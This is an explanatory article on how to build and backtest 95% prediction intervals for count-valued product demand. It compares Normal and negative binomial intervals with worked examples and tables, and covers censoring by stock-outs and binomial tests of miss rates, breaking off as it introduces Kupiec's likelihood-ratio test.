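# Checking the coverage of 95% prediction intervals for count-valued demand: Normal and negative binomial forecasts compared

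## Demand counts, forecast distributions and what a 95% interval promises

Demand forecasting estimates how many units of a product customers will buy in a future day, week or month. Shops, wholesalers and spare-parts depots use these estimates to decide how much to order. Along with a single best estimate, many forecasting programs give a range, such as 2 to 11 units, and the probability that sales will fall within it, usually 95%. Anyone with records of past ranges and sales can check that probability by counting how often sales fell inside the range. This is fairly simple for products that sell by the thousand. It is harder when weekly sales are 0, 1 or 3 units, because the bell-shaped Normal distribution behind many of these ranges describes such small counts poorly, and because whole-number ranges rarely have a probability of exactly 95%.

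### Unit sales as counts

A unit sales series records how many units of one product were sold in each period, often at one store. The counts are whole numbers, except for goods sold by weight, and they are not negative unless the record subtracts returns. They also tend to be skewed, because demand for a product that averages two units a week can fall at most two units below the average but can exceed it by ten. In *Retail forecasting*, Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018) attribute much of the volatility in product-level sales to promotions, holidays, weather and similar influences, and add that stock-outs hide part of the demand from the sales record.

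Zeros are common in demand counts. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, released four demand data sets in which the share of zeros is 22% (monthly demand for car parts), 24% (daily pasta sales), 51% (a sample of daily Walmart sales) and 90% (monthly demand for Royal Air Force spare parts). Forecasters call such series intermittent. Fildes and colleagues classed 861 of 1,373 household cleaning items at a British retailer as strongly intermittent on daily sales. The share of zeros also depends on the length of the period. According to the textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand*, an item with high weekly sales may have low daily sales and mostly zero hourly sales.

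### From one number to a range

A point forecast is a single number, so it leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know about such a series. The same chapter compares a product that sells one unit every 10 weeks with a product that sells ten units every 100 weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, but the variance of weekly demand is about 0.09 for the first and 0.99 for the second, so they need different stocks. Error measures for point forecasts can also mislead badly. *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2010) compared methods on 1,046 car parts. A forecast of zero for every part in every month had the best mean absolute scaled error, a common measure of this kind, but a stock controller who followed it would hold no safety stock.

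The fuller alternative is a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible future value of demand. Forecasters often report a few of its quantiles. The 97.5% quantile, for example, is the value that demand should stay at or below with probability 97.5%. *The M5 uncertainty competition* describes a forecasting contest on Walmart sales that required nine quantiles per series, including the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Those two are the usual ends of a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain one future observation with probability 95%. In an example from the textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty*, a Normal predictive distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 20 gives a 95% interval from 460.8 to 539.2.

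Prediction intervals are often confused with confidence intervals for the mean. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that a confidence interval estimates a fixed but unknown parameter, while a prediction interval concerns a future value that is still random at the time of the forecast. If the mean of 500 came from 100 independent past observations, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 496 to 504, and demand on most days would fall outside it. More history shrinks the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval must stay wide enough to reflect the day-to-day variation in demand.

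Coverage is the word for how often the range contains the outcome, and it needs a few distinctions.

- Nominal coverage is the probability stated with the interval, here 95%.
- Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes in a test period that fell inside their intervals. With limits L and U and sales y in each of n periods, it is the number of periods in which L ≤ y ≤ U, divided by n.
- Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all the forecasts under test.
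- Conditional coverage is coverage given what the forecaster knew at the time, such as the season or a planned promotion.

Marginal coverage can be right while conditional coverage is badly wrong. Suppose one week in ten has a promotion and the intervals ignore it. If they contain demand in 99% of ordinary weeks and 59% of promotion weeks, the average is 95%. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, found this problem in intervals built from the quantiles of a model's past forecast errors. They proved that such intervals reach the right average coverage as the history grows, even if the forecasting model is wrong, provided the series' statistical behaviour is stable over time. The result does not guarantee the right coverage under specific known conditions in which the forecasts are biased.

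### The Normal, the Poisson and the negative binomial

Forecasts of unit sales commonly use three distributions, which differ mainly in their means and variances. The Normal has a mean μ and a variance σ² that the forecaster can set independently. It is symmetric, continuous and unbounded, so its possible values include 2.43 units and −1 unit. This hardly matters for fast sellers. In the simulations in *Count data and intermittent demand*, Normal and Poisson demand look much alike at 20 units a month but plainly different at 0.2. A Normal distribution with mean and variance both equal to 0.2 puts about a third of its probability below zero.

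The Poisson distribution describes the number of purchases when customers arrive independently, at a constant average rate, and each buys one unit. Its single parameter is both its mean and its variance. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 20 therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.5, however much the observed demand varies.

Real demand usually varies more than a Poisson distribution allows, a condition called overdispersion. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, plotted the variance against the mean for 30,490 Walmart item-and-store series and found almost all of them clearly above the Poisson line. The series also had far more zeros than fitted Poisson distributions predicted, and negative binomial fits came much closer. Among the US car parts that Snyder and colleagues studied, the variance averaged 2.3 times the mean. However, *Compound Demand Distributions*, a textbook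 chapter, reviews evidence that the Poisson fits a significant minority of stock items well. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) treats the Poisson, the simplest count model, as the starting point, to be relaxed only when the residuals vary more than it allows.

The negative binomial distribution is the standard next step. It keeps the Poisson's whole, non-negative values and adds a second parameter for the spread. One derivation starts from a Poisson whose rate changes from week to week, say with the weather or a rival's prices. Call the rate in a given week Λ, and let it follow a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, with mean μ and shape r. The variance of Λ is then μ²/r. Once the rate for the week is fixed, demand Y is Poisson, so its mean and its variance both equal Λ. The law of total variance adds the average variance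 within weeks to the variance of the weekly rates:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Λ)] + Var(E[Y | Λ]) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ) = μ + μ²/r

The first term is the Poisson's own randomness and the second comes from the moving rate. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over the gamma distribution gives the full negative binomial, where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions:

P(Y = y) = [Γ(y + r) / (Γ(r) y!)] × [r/(r + μ)]^r × [μ/(r + μ)]^y

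The negative binomial probability of zero demand is [r/(r + μ)]^r. With a mean of 1, the chance of a week without sales is 37% under the Poisson and 50% under a negative binomial with r = 1, so overdispersion may explain part of an apparent excess of zeros.

Snyder and colleagues describe a second way to derive the same distribution. Orders arrive as a Poisson process, the size of each order follows a logarithmic series distribution, and the total per period is negative binomial. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit whether the buying rate varies or customers buy in batches.

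The dispersion parameter r works in reverse: a smaller r means more spread. The table gives the variance at several means.

| Mean μ | Poisson | r = 50 | r = 5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 100 | 420 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 2,100 | 10,100 |

A negative binomial with r = 5 is hard to tell from a Poisson at a mean of 1, but at a mean of 100 it has 21 times the Poisson variance. An error in r that barely affects the intervals for low-demand weeks can therefore distort those for high-demand weeks.

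Software and papers write the negative binomial's parameters in different ways, so it is easy to copy a value across incorrectly. *QuantileMix* (2026), the documentation of a Python package, uses a size θ with variance μ + μ²/θ, so θ is r. *Switch-Hurdle* (2026), which describes a neural forecasting model for retail demand, uses variance μ + αμ², so α is 1/r. At a mean of 5, α = 0.2 gives a variance of 10, but misreading it as r = 0.2 gives 130. Other programs take r and a probability p, commonly defined as r/(r + μ), though some use one minus that.

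Snyder and colleagues use another variant of the model, with parameters a and b and mean a/b, in which b is fixed and a varies in proportion to the mean. The variance is then a constant multiple of the mean, μ(1 + 1/b). With b = 1, the variance at a mean of 5 is 10, the same as for r = 5, but at a mean of 20 it is 40, compared with 100 for r = 5.

A prediction interval for counts can only widen by whole units, so its probability rises in jumps. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 0.2, the range that holds only zero has probability 82% and the range 0 to 1 has probability 98%, so an interval with at least 95% probability must include 1. The probability a count model assigns to its own interval, its model-implied coverage, is therefore usually above 95%.

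### What the interval has to allow for

Even a forecaster who knew the true distribution of demand would face its random variation, and in practice there are other sources of uncertainty. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), Rob Hyndman lists four sources: the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the past data, and whether the process that produced those data will continue. Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) separates out a fifth, the settings that determine a model's size, such as how many past values it uses. A confidence interval usually covers only the uncertainty in the parameter estimates.

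These sources differ a good deal in size. Chatfield says that estimating the parameters affects coverage by an amount of order 1/n for n observations, which is noticeable when n is below about 50, especially for models with many parameters. In the simplest case, a Normal with a known variance and an estimated mean, the interval should be 5% wider than the textbook formula gives when n is 10, and 1% wider when n is 50. The spread is harder to estimate than the mean. Ziel notes that errors in the mean model carry over into the variance model, which therefore overfits more easily.

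A wrong model and a changing future are probably the larger problems, and more history may not fix either. Demand for a spare part may rise as the machines age and then fall as owners scrap them, and a model fitted to the rise contains no information about the fall. Hyndman reports that in a study published in 2002, nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages of past values, covered only 71% to 87% of later outcomes. Intervals are not always too narrow, however. *Choice under uncertainty* reports, as a mild surprise, that prediction intervals in the M5 contest reached their required coverage.

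### Width, and the end that matters most

Prediction intervals have to be judged on their width as well as their coverage. A range from zero to a million units will contain next week's sales of almost any product, but it is too wide to help anyone decide how much to order. A forecaster could even achieve exactly 95% coverage by issuing that range in 19 weeks out of 20 and a range that cannot contain the sales in the twentieth. If two sets of intervals both achieve their stated coverage, including under the conditions that matter to the user, the narrower set is more useful.

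The two ends of the interval are not equally important for stock decisions. The baker in *Choice under uncertainty* makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for $1.50 and gives away what is left. Each unsold bagel costs 10 cents and each missed sale loses $1.40 in profit, so the baker should aim to meet the whole day's demand with probability 1.40/(1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%. With a Normal forecast of mean 500 and standard deviation 80, that means making 618 bagels, and the calculation does not use the lower limit of the forecast.

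For slow sellers, the lower limit is often zero, which carries no information because demand cannot fall below zero. Damato and colleagues left the low quantiles out of their evaluation because most models put them at zero for most series. When the lower limit is zero, every miss is above the interval. This is a reason to record separately the upper and lower miss rates, which are the shares of outcomes above and below the interval. For a continuous outcome, the target is 2.5% on each side.

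For a product with mean weekly demand of 5, a Poisson forecast gives a 95% interval of 1 to 10. Under that forecast, a shop that stocks 10 units each week would expect to run out about once in 73 weeks. If demand is really negative binomial with the same mean and r = 5, the interval's coverage falls only to 91%, but the shop will run out about once in 17 weeks. It would need to stock 12 units to bring the weekly risk of running out below 2.5%.

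## How Normal and negative binomial intervals are built, and where the Normal goes wrong

Normal and negative binomial intervals both start from a forecast of mean demand and an estimate of how much demand varies around it. The Normal limits are the mean plus and minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The negative binomial limits come from adding up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more units of demand until the total reaches the level set for each limit. For a slow-moving item, the two upper limits can differ considerably even when both methods use the correct mean and variance.

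### Building the Normal interval

A 95% Normal interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ, where μ is the forecast mean and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors. The multiplier is 1.96 because a Normal distribution has 2.5% of its probability more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean and another 2.5% more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. For an 80% interval, the multiplier is 1.28.

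Estimating σ takes most of the work. The simplest estimate is the root mean square of past one-step forecast errors, which gives every week the same σ. A more careful approach lets σ depend on the mean, for example through the negative binomial formula σ² = μ + μ²/r. The interval still comes from a Normal distribution, but it widens as the mean rises. Forecasts several weeks ahead usually need a larger σ, because the level of demand can drift in the meantime.

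### Building the negative binomial interval

If the mean has been roughly constant, the forecaster can estimate the negative binomial's r by rearranging the variance formula to get r = m²/(s² − m), where m is the average of past demand and s² is its variance. An average of 4 and a variance of 20 give r = 16/16 = 1. If s² is no larger than m, the formula gives no usable value, and the Poisson is the natural fallback.

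When the mean changes over time, r has to be estimated differently. Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried, who wrote the R package tscount for count time series, divide each squared error by the variance predicted for that period, μ + μ²/r, where μ is that period's mean. They then choose the r that makes these ratios add up to the number of observations minus the number of parameters in the model for the mean.

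With μ and r in hand, the rest is counting:

1. Calculate the probability of 0 units, 1 unit, 2 units and so on from the negative binomial formula.
2. Add them up as you go, to get the probability F(k) that demand is k units or fewer.
3. Take as the lower limit the smallest k for which F(k) is at least 2.5%.
4. Take as the upper limit the smallest k for which F(k) is at least 97.5%.

R Documentation's *The Negative Binomial Distribution* defines the quantile in the same way, so the R command qnbinom(0.975, size = 1, mu = 4) returns the upper limit directly. This definition leaves at most 2.5% of the probability on each side of the interval, so coverage is at least 95% if the model is right.

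This is the equal-tailed interval. The alternative is the shortest set of counts with at least 95% probability. To build it, the forecaster starts with the most likely count and keeps adding the next most likely until their total probability reaches 95%. Liboschik and colleagues offer both in their package and say the two are often identical in practice. The intervals differ most when demand is strongly skewed, as it is for many slow sellers.

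### One slow-moving item in full

Suppose weekly demand for an item is negative binomial with μ = 4 and r = 1. The variance is 4 + 16/1 = 20 and the standard deviation is 4.47. With r = 1, the chance of zero demand is 20% and each higher count is 0.8 times as likely as the one before, so the chance that demand exceeds k units is 0.8 to the power k + 1.

The Normal interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 4.47, or −4.8 to 12.8. It contains any demand of 12 units or fewer, which has probability 1 − 0.8¹³, or 94.5%. In the other 5.5% of weeks, demand is above the interval, since it cannot be negative.

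For the equal-tailed negative binomial interval, F(0) is already 20%, so the lower limit is 0. F(15) is 97.2% and F(16) is 97.7%, so the upper limit is 16, and the interval covers 97.7% of weeks. The shortest set with at least 95% coverage also starts at 0, the most likely count, but ends at 13 units and covers 95.6% of weeks.

| Interval | Limits | Coverage | Missed below | Missed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
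| Normal | −4.8 to 12.8 | 94.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Negative binomial, equal-tailed | 0 to 16 | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Negative binomial, shortest | 0 to 13 | 95.6% | 0% | 4.4% |

The Normal interval's coverage is only half a percentage point off 95%, because two errors nearly cancel. Under the Normal model, demand should fall below the interval in 2.5% of weeks and above it in 2.5%, but it actually never falls below and falls above in 5.5%. Ranking the intervals by how close their coverage is to 95% would put the Normal first and the equal-tailed negative binomial interval last, although the latter uses the true distribution of demand.

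This matters to anyone who uses the upper limit to set stock. A shop that starts each week with 12 units, the largest whole number in the Normal interval, will run short about once in 18 weeks, compared with about once in 44 weeks if it starts with 16. The shortest set's upper limit of 13 is a valid end for a 95% range, but it is not the 97.5% quantile, because demand exceeds it in 4.4% of weeks.

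### Cutting at zero and rounding

Many forecasters adjust a Normal interval before publishing it, usually starting by replacing a negative lower limit with zero. In the example, this gives an interval of 0 to 12.8, which looks more sensible and is 4.8 units narrower. Coverage stays at 94.5% because demand is never negative, and the upper miss rate stays at 5.5%.

A forecaster can instead truncate the distribution, which means discarding the part of the Normal curve below zero, scaling up the rest to total 100%, and reading off new quantiles. In the example, 18.6% of the curve lies below zero. Removing it raises the mean from 4 to about 5.5 units, which biases the forecast, and changes the 95% interval to 0.3 to 13.2. That interval covers only 76% of outcomes because it excludes zero, the most common one. Rounding the lower limit down to zero restores most of the lost coverage, but a program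 that checks sales against the unrounded limits will still report 76%.

Rounding the upper limit of 12.8 down to 12 doesn't change coverage, because both limits include the same counts. Rounding it up to 13 raises coverage to 95.6% and gives the same counts as the shortest negative binomial set, but the upper miss rate is still 4.4%, well above 2.5%. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, always round Normal forecasts up to the next whole number, and report that for upper quantiles this works better than rounding to the nearest whole number.

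### Allowing for estimated parameters

The example treats μ and r as known, but a forecaster has to estimate them from past sales. Most software uses the estimates as if they were exact, and Liboschik and colleagues warn that the intervals from their own package ignore the uncertainty in those estimates.

Simulation can deal with the parameters, though not with a wrong model:

1. Draw a plausible pair of values for μ and r. One way is to simulate a new sales history from the fitted model and estimate both parameters again. A faster way is to draw them from the approximate Normal distribution of the estimates.
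2. Draw one future demand from the negative binomial with those values.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated demands, or the shortest range that holds 95% of them.

For forecasts several weeks ahead, the second step has to simulate the weeks in order, so that each simulated demand can affect the next week's mean.

If r is known, a formula can replace the simulation. Dang and Krishnamoorthy (2021), in *Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and tolerance intervals for negative binomial distributions*, start from the probability p = r/(r + μ). They represent the uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and average the negative binomial over it. Suppose the slow-moving item has sold 40 units in ten weeks. The plug-in interval is 0 to 16, but their equal-tailed method gives 0 to 20. After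 fifty weeks and 200 units, their method gives 0 to 17, so most of the adjustment disappears within a year.

Dang and Krishnamoorthy also calculated how often such intervals contain the outcome. One of their cases is equivalent to using ten weeks of sales of this item to predict its total over the next five weeks. In that case, the equal-tailed interval had coverage of 94.7% and an average width of 52.5 units, while the version that collects the most likely counts had coverage of 95.7% and an average width of 49.9 units. The second version usually had higher coverage across the cases they tabulated, and they recommend it over the equal-tailed one. That advice suits a user who wants a short range with the right total coverage, but it doesn't address the problem of a buyer who needs a particular upper quantile.

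These calculations take the dispersion parameter r as given, but r is often harder to estimate than the mean. The negative binomial gives the right upper limit only if r is about right. If the forecaster estimated r = 2 for the example item, with the mean still correct, the equal-tailed interval would be 0 to 13. Demand would exceed it in 4.4% of weeks, almost as often as it exceeds the Normal interval.

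### Four faults of the Normal

In the example, the Normal had the correct mean and variance, so its errors come from its shape. It gave 18.6% of its probability to negative sales, which cannot happen. The lower limit of its 95% interval is therefore negative. Sales can never fall below that limit, so the 2.5% of misses meant for that side never occur.

The Normal's symmetry does more harm, because it makes the upper limit too low. The Normal is symmetric about its mean of 4 units, whereas actual demand is 3 units or fewer in 59% of weeks and has a long upper tail. The 97.5% quantile of actual demand is 12 units above the mean, but the Normal's is only 8.8 units above it.

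Fractional limits are a smaller problem, but they make the results erratic. For an item with μ = 4 and r = 50, whose demand is close to Poisson, the Normal's upper limit is 8.07, so a week with 8 sales counts as a hit and the upper miss rate is 2.6%. If the estimate of σ were 5% lower, the limit would be 7.9, a week with 8 sales would count as a miss, and the rate would jump to 5.8%. Negative binomial limits also move in jumps, but with correct parameters the quantile rule never leaves more than 2.5% of outcomes above the upper limit.

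The fourth fault, which the example did not show, is a spread that ignores the mean. It arises when a forecaster fits one variance to the whole series. Suppose an item with r = 5 sells an average of 2 units in an ordinary week and 12 in a promotion week. Its standard deviation is 1.7 in ordinary weeks and 6.4 in promotion weeks, so a single σ between these values makes the interval too wide in ordinary weeks and too narrow during promotions. Seasonal peaks cause the same problem. The fault comes from how people usually fit the Normal, not from its shape, so a forecaster can avoid it by using σ² = μ + μ²/r.

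### What a larger mean cures

Fractional limits matter less as sales volume grows, but high volume does not remove all of the Normal interval's problems. At r = 1, a single unit is 22% of a standard deviation when the mean is 4, 5% when it is 20 and 1% when it is 100. At a mean of 100, it makes almost no difference whether the upper limit is 296.9 or 297.1.

Negative values fade only if r is large enough. The probability that a Normal distribution places below zero depends on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero:

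μ/σ = 1/√(1/μ + 1/r)

As μ grows, 1/μ approaches zero and the ratio approaches √r. The lower limit is positive only if the ratio exceeds 1.96, which requires 1/μ + 1/r to be below 0.26. With r = 50, the lower limit is positive once the mean exceeds about 4.2, and with r = 5, once it exceeds about 16.6. With r = 1, the lower limit is negative however large the mean is.

Skewness, the standard measure of how lopsided a distribution is, behaves in the same way. It is 0 for a Normal distribution, and for a negative binomial it is

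skewness = (r + 2μ)/√(rμ(r + μ))

For a Poisson, where r is infinite, this reduces to 1/√μ and falls towards zero as the mean grows, but for a fixed r it falls only as far as 2/√r. This is because, when the mean is large, the Poisson randomness within each week is tiny compared with the week-to-week variation in the buying rate. Demand then takes on the shape of the gamma distribution that the rate follows, whose skewness depends only on r.

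The table shows the Normal interval applied to negative binomial demand at three means and three values of r, with the correct mean and variance in each case.

| r | μ | Normal interval | Normal probability below zero | Skewness of demand | Missed below | Missed above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4.8 to 12.8 | 18.6% | 2.01 | 0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 20 | −20.2 to 60.2 | 16.5% | 2.00 | 0% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
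| 1 | 100 | −97.0 to 297.0 | 16.0% | 2.00 | 0% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 4 | −1.3 to 9.3 | 6.8% | 0.97 | 0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.4 to 39.6 | 2.3% | 0.90 | under 0.1% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 100 | 10.2 to 189.8 | 1.5% | 0.89 | under 0.1% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 4 | −0.1 to 8.1 | 2.7% | 0.56 | 0% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 50 | 20 | 9.6 to 30.4 | under 0.1% | 0.34 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 100 | 66.1 to 133.9 | under 0.1% | 0.29 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 94.8% |

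Coverage is at least 94.5% in every row, so you would find little wrong with these intervals by checking only total coverage. But the upper miss rate stays at about twice its target at r = 1, however much the item sells, and settles a little above 4% at r = 5. Even with r = 100 and a very large mean, it would still be about 3.0%.

The Normal's upper limit can be too high or too low, depending on the kind of count. Homburg and colleagues approximated several simulated count processes, in which each count depends on the last, by Normal processes with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. For Poisson counts, the Normal's 95% quantile, rounded up, was mostly at or above the true one, so a user would have been slightly too cautious. For negative binomial counts with a variance 2.4 times the mean, it tended to fall below the true quantile, mainly at the larger means they tried, which they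 attributed to the negative binomial's heavier upper tail. At the 99% and 99.5% levels, the Normal quantile was too low more often, even for Poisson counts. They conclude that forecasters should avoid Normal approximations for counts, and they also favour count models in their later simulation study of full intervals, *A performance analysis of prediction intervals for count time series* (2021).

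### When the Normal is good enough

Forecasters still use the Normal for practical reasons. According to *Count data and intermittent demand*, it makes the calculations in forecasting software much easier, from choosing smoothing parameters to finding the prediction distribution. It also needs only a mean and a standard deviation, which nearly every forecasting program reports.

Textbooks sometimes give a threshold for treating counts as continuous. *Time series of counts* says that doing so has no perceivable effect on the forecasts if the smallest count is at least 100. This rule is sound for fractional limits, but it applies to the smallest count, not the average. An item with a mean of 100 and r = 5 quite often sells fewer than 50 units, so it does not meet the threshold. Its upper miss rate in the table is 4.4%.

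*Count data and intermittent demand* advises forecasters to lengthen the time unit or combine locations where they can, because the totals are easier to forecast. This also makes the Normal more accurate when the periods are independent. If weekly demands are independent and negative binomial with the same μ and r, the total of n weeks is negative binomial with mean nμ and dispersion parameter nr, so r grows along with the mean. Over 13 weeks, the example item has a mean demand of 52 and r = 13, its skewness falls from 2.01 to 0.56, and the Normal's upper miss rate falls to 3.8%. An item with a weekly mean of 52 and r = 1 has the same volume, but its skewness is 2.00 and the Normal's upper miss rate is 5.2%. The Normal improves less if the combined demands rise and fall together, as sales in neighbouring shops do when the weather changes.

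Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, give the most detailed defence of the Normal and also set out its limits. They studied exponential smoothing models for series that cannot go below zero, and concluded that the Normal is adequate for estimating the model and for forecasting one period ahead. In one test, they simulated series of 25 values with skewed, lognormal errors and estimated the error variance as if the errors were Normal. The average bias was 1.5% at the largest standard deviation they tried, 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and much less at smaller ones.

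The Normal interval did worse at longer horizons. Akram and colleagues took a series at a level of 100 with a standard deviation of about 32, in a model whose level adjusts quickly to new data. One period ahead, the Normal interval was 38 to 162, and the interval from a lognormal model was 54 to 186. Ten periods ahead, the Normal interval was −61 to 261 and the lognormal one was 15 to 657. The upper limits were fairly close at one period but differed by a factor of 2.5 at ten. When the level adjusted more slowly, the Normal's ten-period interval stayed positive, at 17 to 183, but its upper limit was still well below the lognormal model's 236.

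When simulations produce negative sales, Akram and colleagues suggest dropping the affected paths or setting a floor just above zero, but only if negative values are rare. They regard frequent negative values as a sign that the model does not suit the data. By that standard, the Normal is unsuitable for the slow-moving item above, because nearly one in five simulated weeks would have negative sales. Their preferred replacement, the lognormal, would not suit this item either, because it is never zero and the item has no sales in a fifth of its weeks.

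Akram and colleagues' sales data support the Normal less than the theory does. For weekly sales of 314 items of costume jewellery, the model with Normal errors gave less accurate point forecasts one week ahead than two lognormal versions, although they call this evidence limited. They did not test intervals or count models in this comparison. The Normal is therefore safest for short-horizon forecasts of items with a large mean and a large r, and a forecaster has to estimate r to identify those items.

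## Running the backtest and testing the miss rate

The true distribution of demand for a real product is unknown, so a forecaster checks 95% intervals by issuing many of them and counting the misses, where demand falls outside the interval. A rolling-origin backtest does this with past data. The forecaster fits the model to sales up to a cut-off date, called the origin, forecasts the periods after it, then moves the origin forward and repeats. Each interval is then compared with an outcome that was not used to fit the model that produced it.

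### Designing the backtest

The forecaster should fix the interval rule before looking at any test results. The rule includes the distribution, the method of estimating μ and r, the choice between equal-tailed and shortest intervals, and any rounding. Someone who tries five rules on the same test period and reports the one with coverage closest to 95% has in effect fitted the rule to that period. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) took unusual care over this in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, which compares forecasting models on public data from four retailers. They wrote down every test period, model and pass rule before the first run of their revised study, and dated each later change. They chose the model settings on earlier periods than those they scored. They also list the analyses they added after seeing the first results, which deserve more caution.

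The other choices concern timing. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists four: the size of the test set, the forecast horizon, the step between origins, and whether the training window expands or keeps a fixed length. An expanding window suits short histories because it uses all the data available at each origin. A single origin is rarely enough. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) notes that it gives only one evaluation point, whereas several origins test the model across different seasons and changes of level.

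Suppose a shop has 156 weeks of sales for one item. It could put the first origin at the end of week 104 and move it forward a week at a time, which gives 52 one-week-ahead forecasts and covers each season once. If deliveries take four weeks, the shop also needs intervals for four weeks ahead and should score them separately. At each origin, the work goes as follows:

1. Fit the model and estimate its spread from sales up to the origin only, refitting as often as the live system would.
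2. Forecast each horizon and store the origin, the target week, the horizon, the mean and both limits.
3. Compare the target week's sales with the stored limits and record the result as below, inside or above.
4. Move the origin forward and start again.

The first step is easy to break by accident. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that test data leak into the training data when analysts normalise, smooth or decompose the whole series before splitting it, or calculate summary features from its full length. For demand intervals, the leak usually comes from seasonal factors or a value of r estimated from all 156 weeks. Using sales from the week before the target week is also a leak if the shop would have had to make the forecast four weeks ahead. Testing only the items that kept selling throughout the test year is another, because it excludes products whose demand collapsed.

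### Why the fitted period flatters a model

Coverage over the weeks used for fitting is a poor substitute for a backtest, because the model was adjusted to match those weeks. In a linear regression with n observations, k estimated coefficients and error variance σ², the average squared residual is about σ²(1 − k/n), while the average squared error for similar new weeks is about σ²(1 + k/n). With 52 weeks and 13 coefficients, say for a trend and monthly effects, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.87σ and the new errors 1.12σ. If the errors are Normal, an interval of 1.96 residual standard deviations either side of the forecast contains about 95% of the fitted weeks but only about 87% of new ones. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − k instead of n, as careful software does, raises the coverage of new weeks to about 92%.

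Coverage falls further when the software has to choose the model's form from the data. Free Range Statistics simulated 10,000 series of 100 values from an ARIMA model, which forecasts from past values and past errors, then fitted models to the first 90 values and tested them on the last 10. When the software was given the correct form, coverage was only just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When it had to choose the form, coverage was noticeably lower and kept falling as the horizon lengthened. These series were easier to forecast than real data because they came from the family of models under test and their behaviour did not change in the last 10 periods.

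### Scoring the limits and the two sides

Sales equal to a limit count as inside the interval. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) uses this convention, defining a miss, or violation, as an outcome outside the closed range from L to U. The code published with the Free Range Statistics simulation uses strict inequalities. That is harmless for continuous values, which almost never equal a limit, but it can ruin a test on counts. For the slow-moving item with μ = 4 and r = 1, the equal-tailed interval of 0 to 16 covers 97.7% of weeks. With strict inequalities, the calculated coverage would be 77.2%, because every week without sales would count as a miss.

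The backtest should count upper and lower misses separately, because total coverage can hide an excess of upper misses, as it did for this item's Normal interval. Storing the interval limits also lets the forecaster check later how large the misses were.

### Stock-outs and censored demand

A shop cannot sell more than it has, so recorded sales are the smaller of demand and available stock. When an item sells out, the observation is censored, meaning we know only that demand was at least as large as sales.

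Censoring affects the backtest most at the upper limit. Suppose the shop uses the Normal interval to set the slow-moving item's stock at 12 units a week. Demand exceeds 12 units in 5.5% of weeks, but sales can't, so the backtest shows no upper misses and 100% coverage. Any shop that sets its stock at or below the forecast's upper limit will get this result, whether the forecast is good or bad.

Censoring also distorts the fit. Average demand is 4 units a week, but average sales are 3.73 with a weekly stock of 12 units and 2.95 with a stock of 6. A model trained on those sales gives lower forecasts, and a shop that uses those forecasts to order will sell out more often.

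Dropping the sold-out weeks does not solve the problem, because they tend to be the weeks with high demand. A better approach is to flag them from stock records and report two miss rates. Suppose 52 weeks include 2 upper misses and 5 other weeks in which the item sold out with sales inside the interval. The true miss rate is 2/52, or 3.8%, if demand stayed inside the interval in all five weeks, and 7/52, or 13.5%, if it was above the interval in all of them. If the two rates are far apart, sales data alone are not enough to judge the interval's coverage. Estimating the lost demand can narrow the gap, but the coverage result then depends partly on the estimation method.

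Public data often lack the records needed for this. Iyer and Dabbeeru note that their data sets, including the Walmart sales used in the M5 contest, have no stock records, so a sell-out looks like low demand. Coverage measured on these data is therefore coverage of sales and probably overstates how often the intervals would contain demand.

### Testing the number of misses

Even a correct interval may miss in more or less than 5% of test weeks by chance, so the forecaster needs to know how much the number of misses can vary. Most of the tests come from banking, where regulators check a bank's value at risk, a loss that its portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes the main tests. Many of them record each forecast as a one if it missed and a zero if it did not.

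If every forecast has the same probability p of a miss and the misses are independent, the number of misses X in n forecasts has a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here p is 0.05, although for counts this target needs a correction. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed. To count extremes in both directions, it is common either to add the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one or to double the probability of the tail in which the result lies.

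Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the probability of the data at the observed miss rate with their probability at the stated rate:

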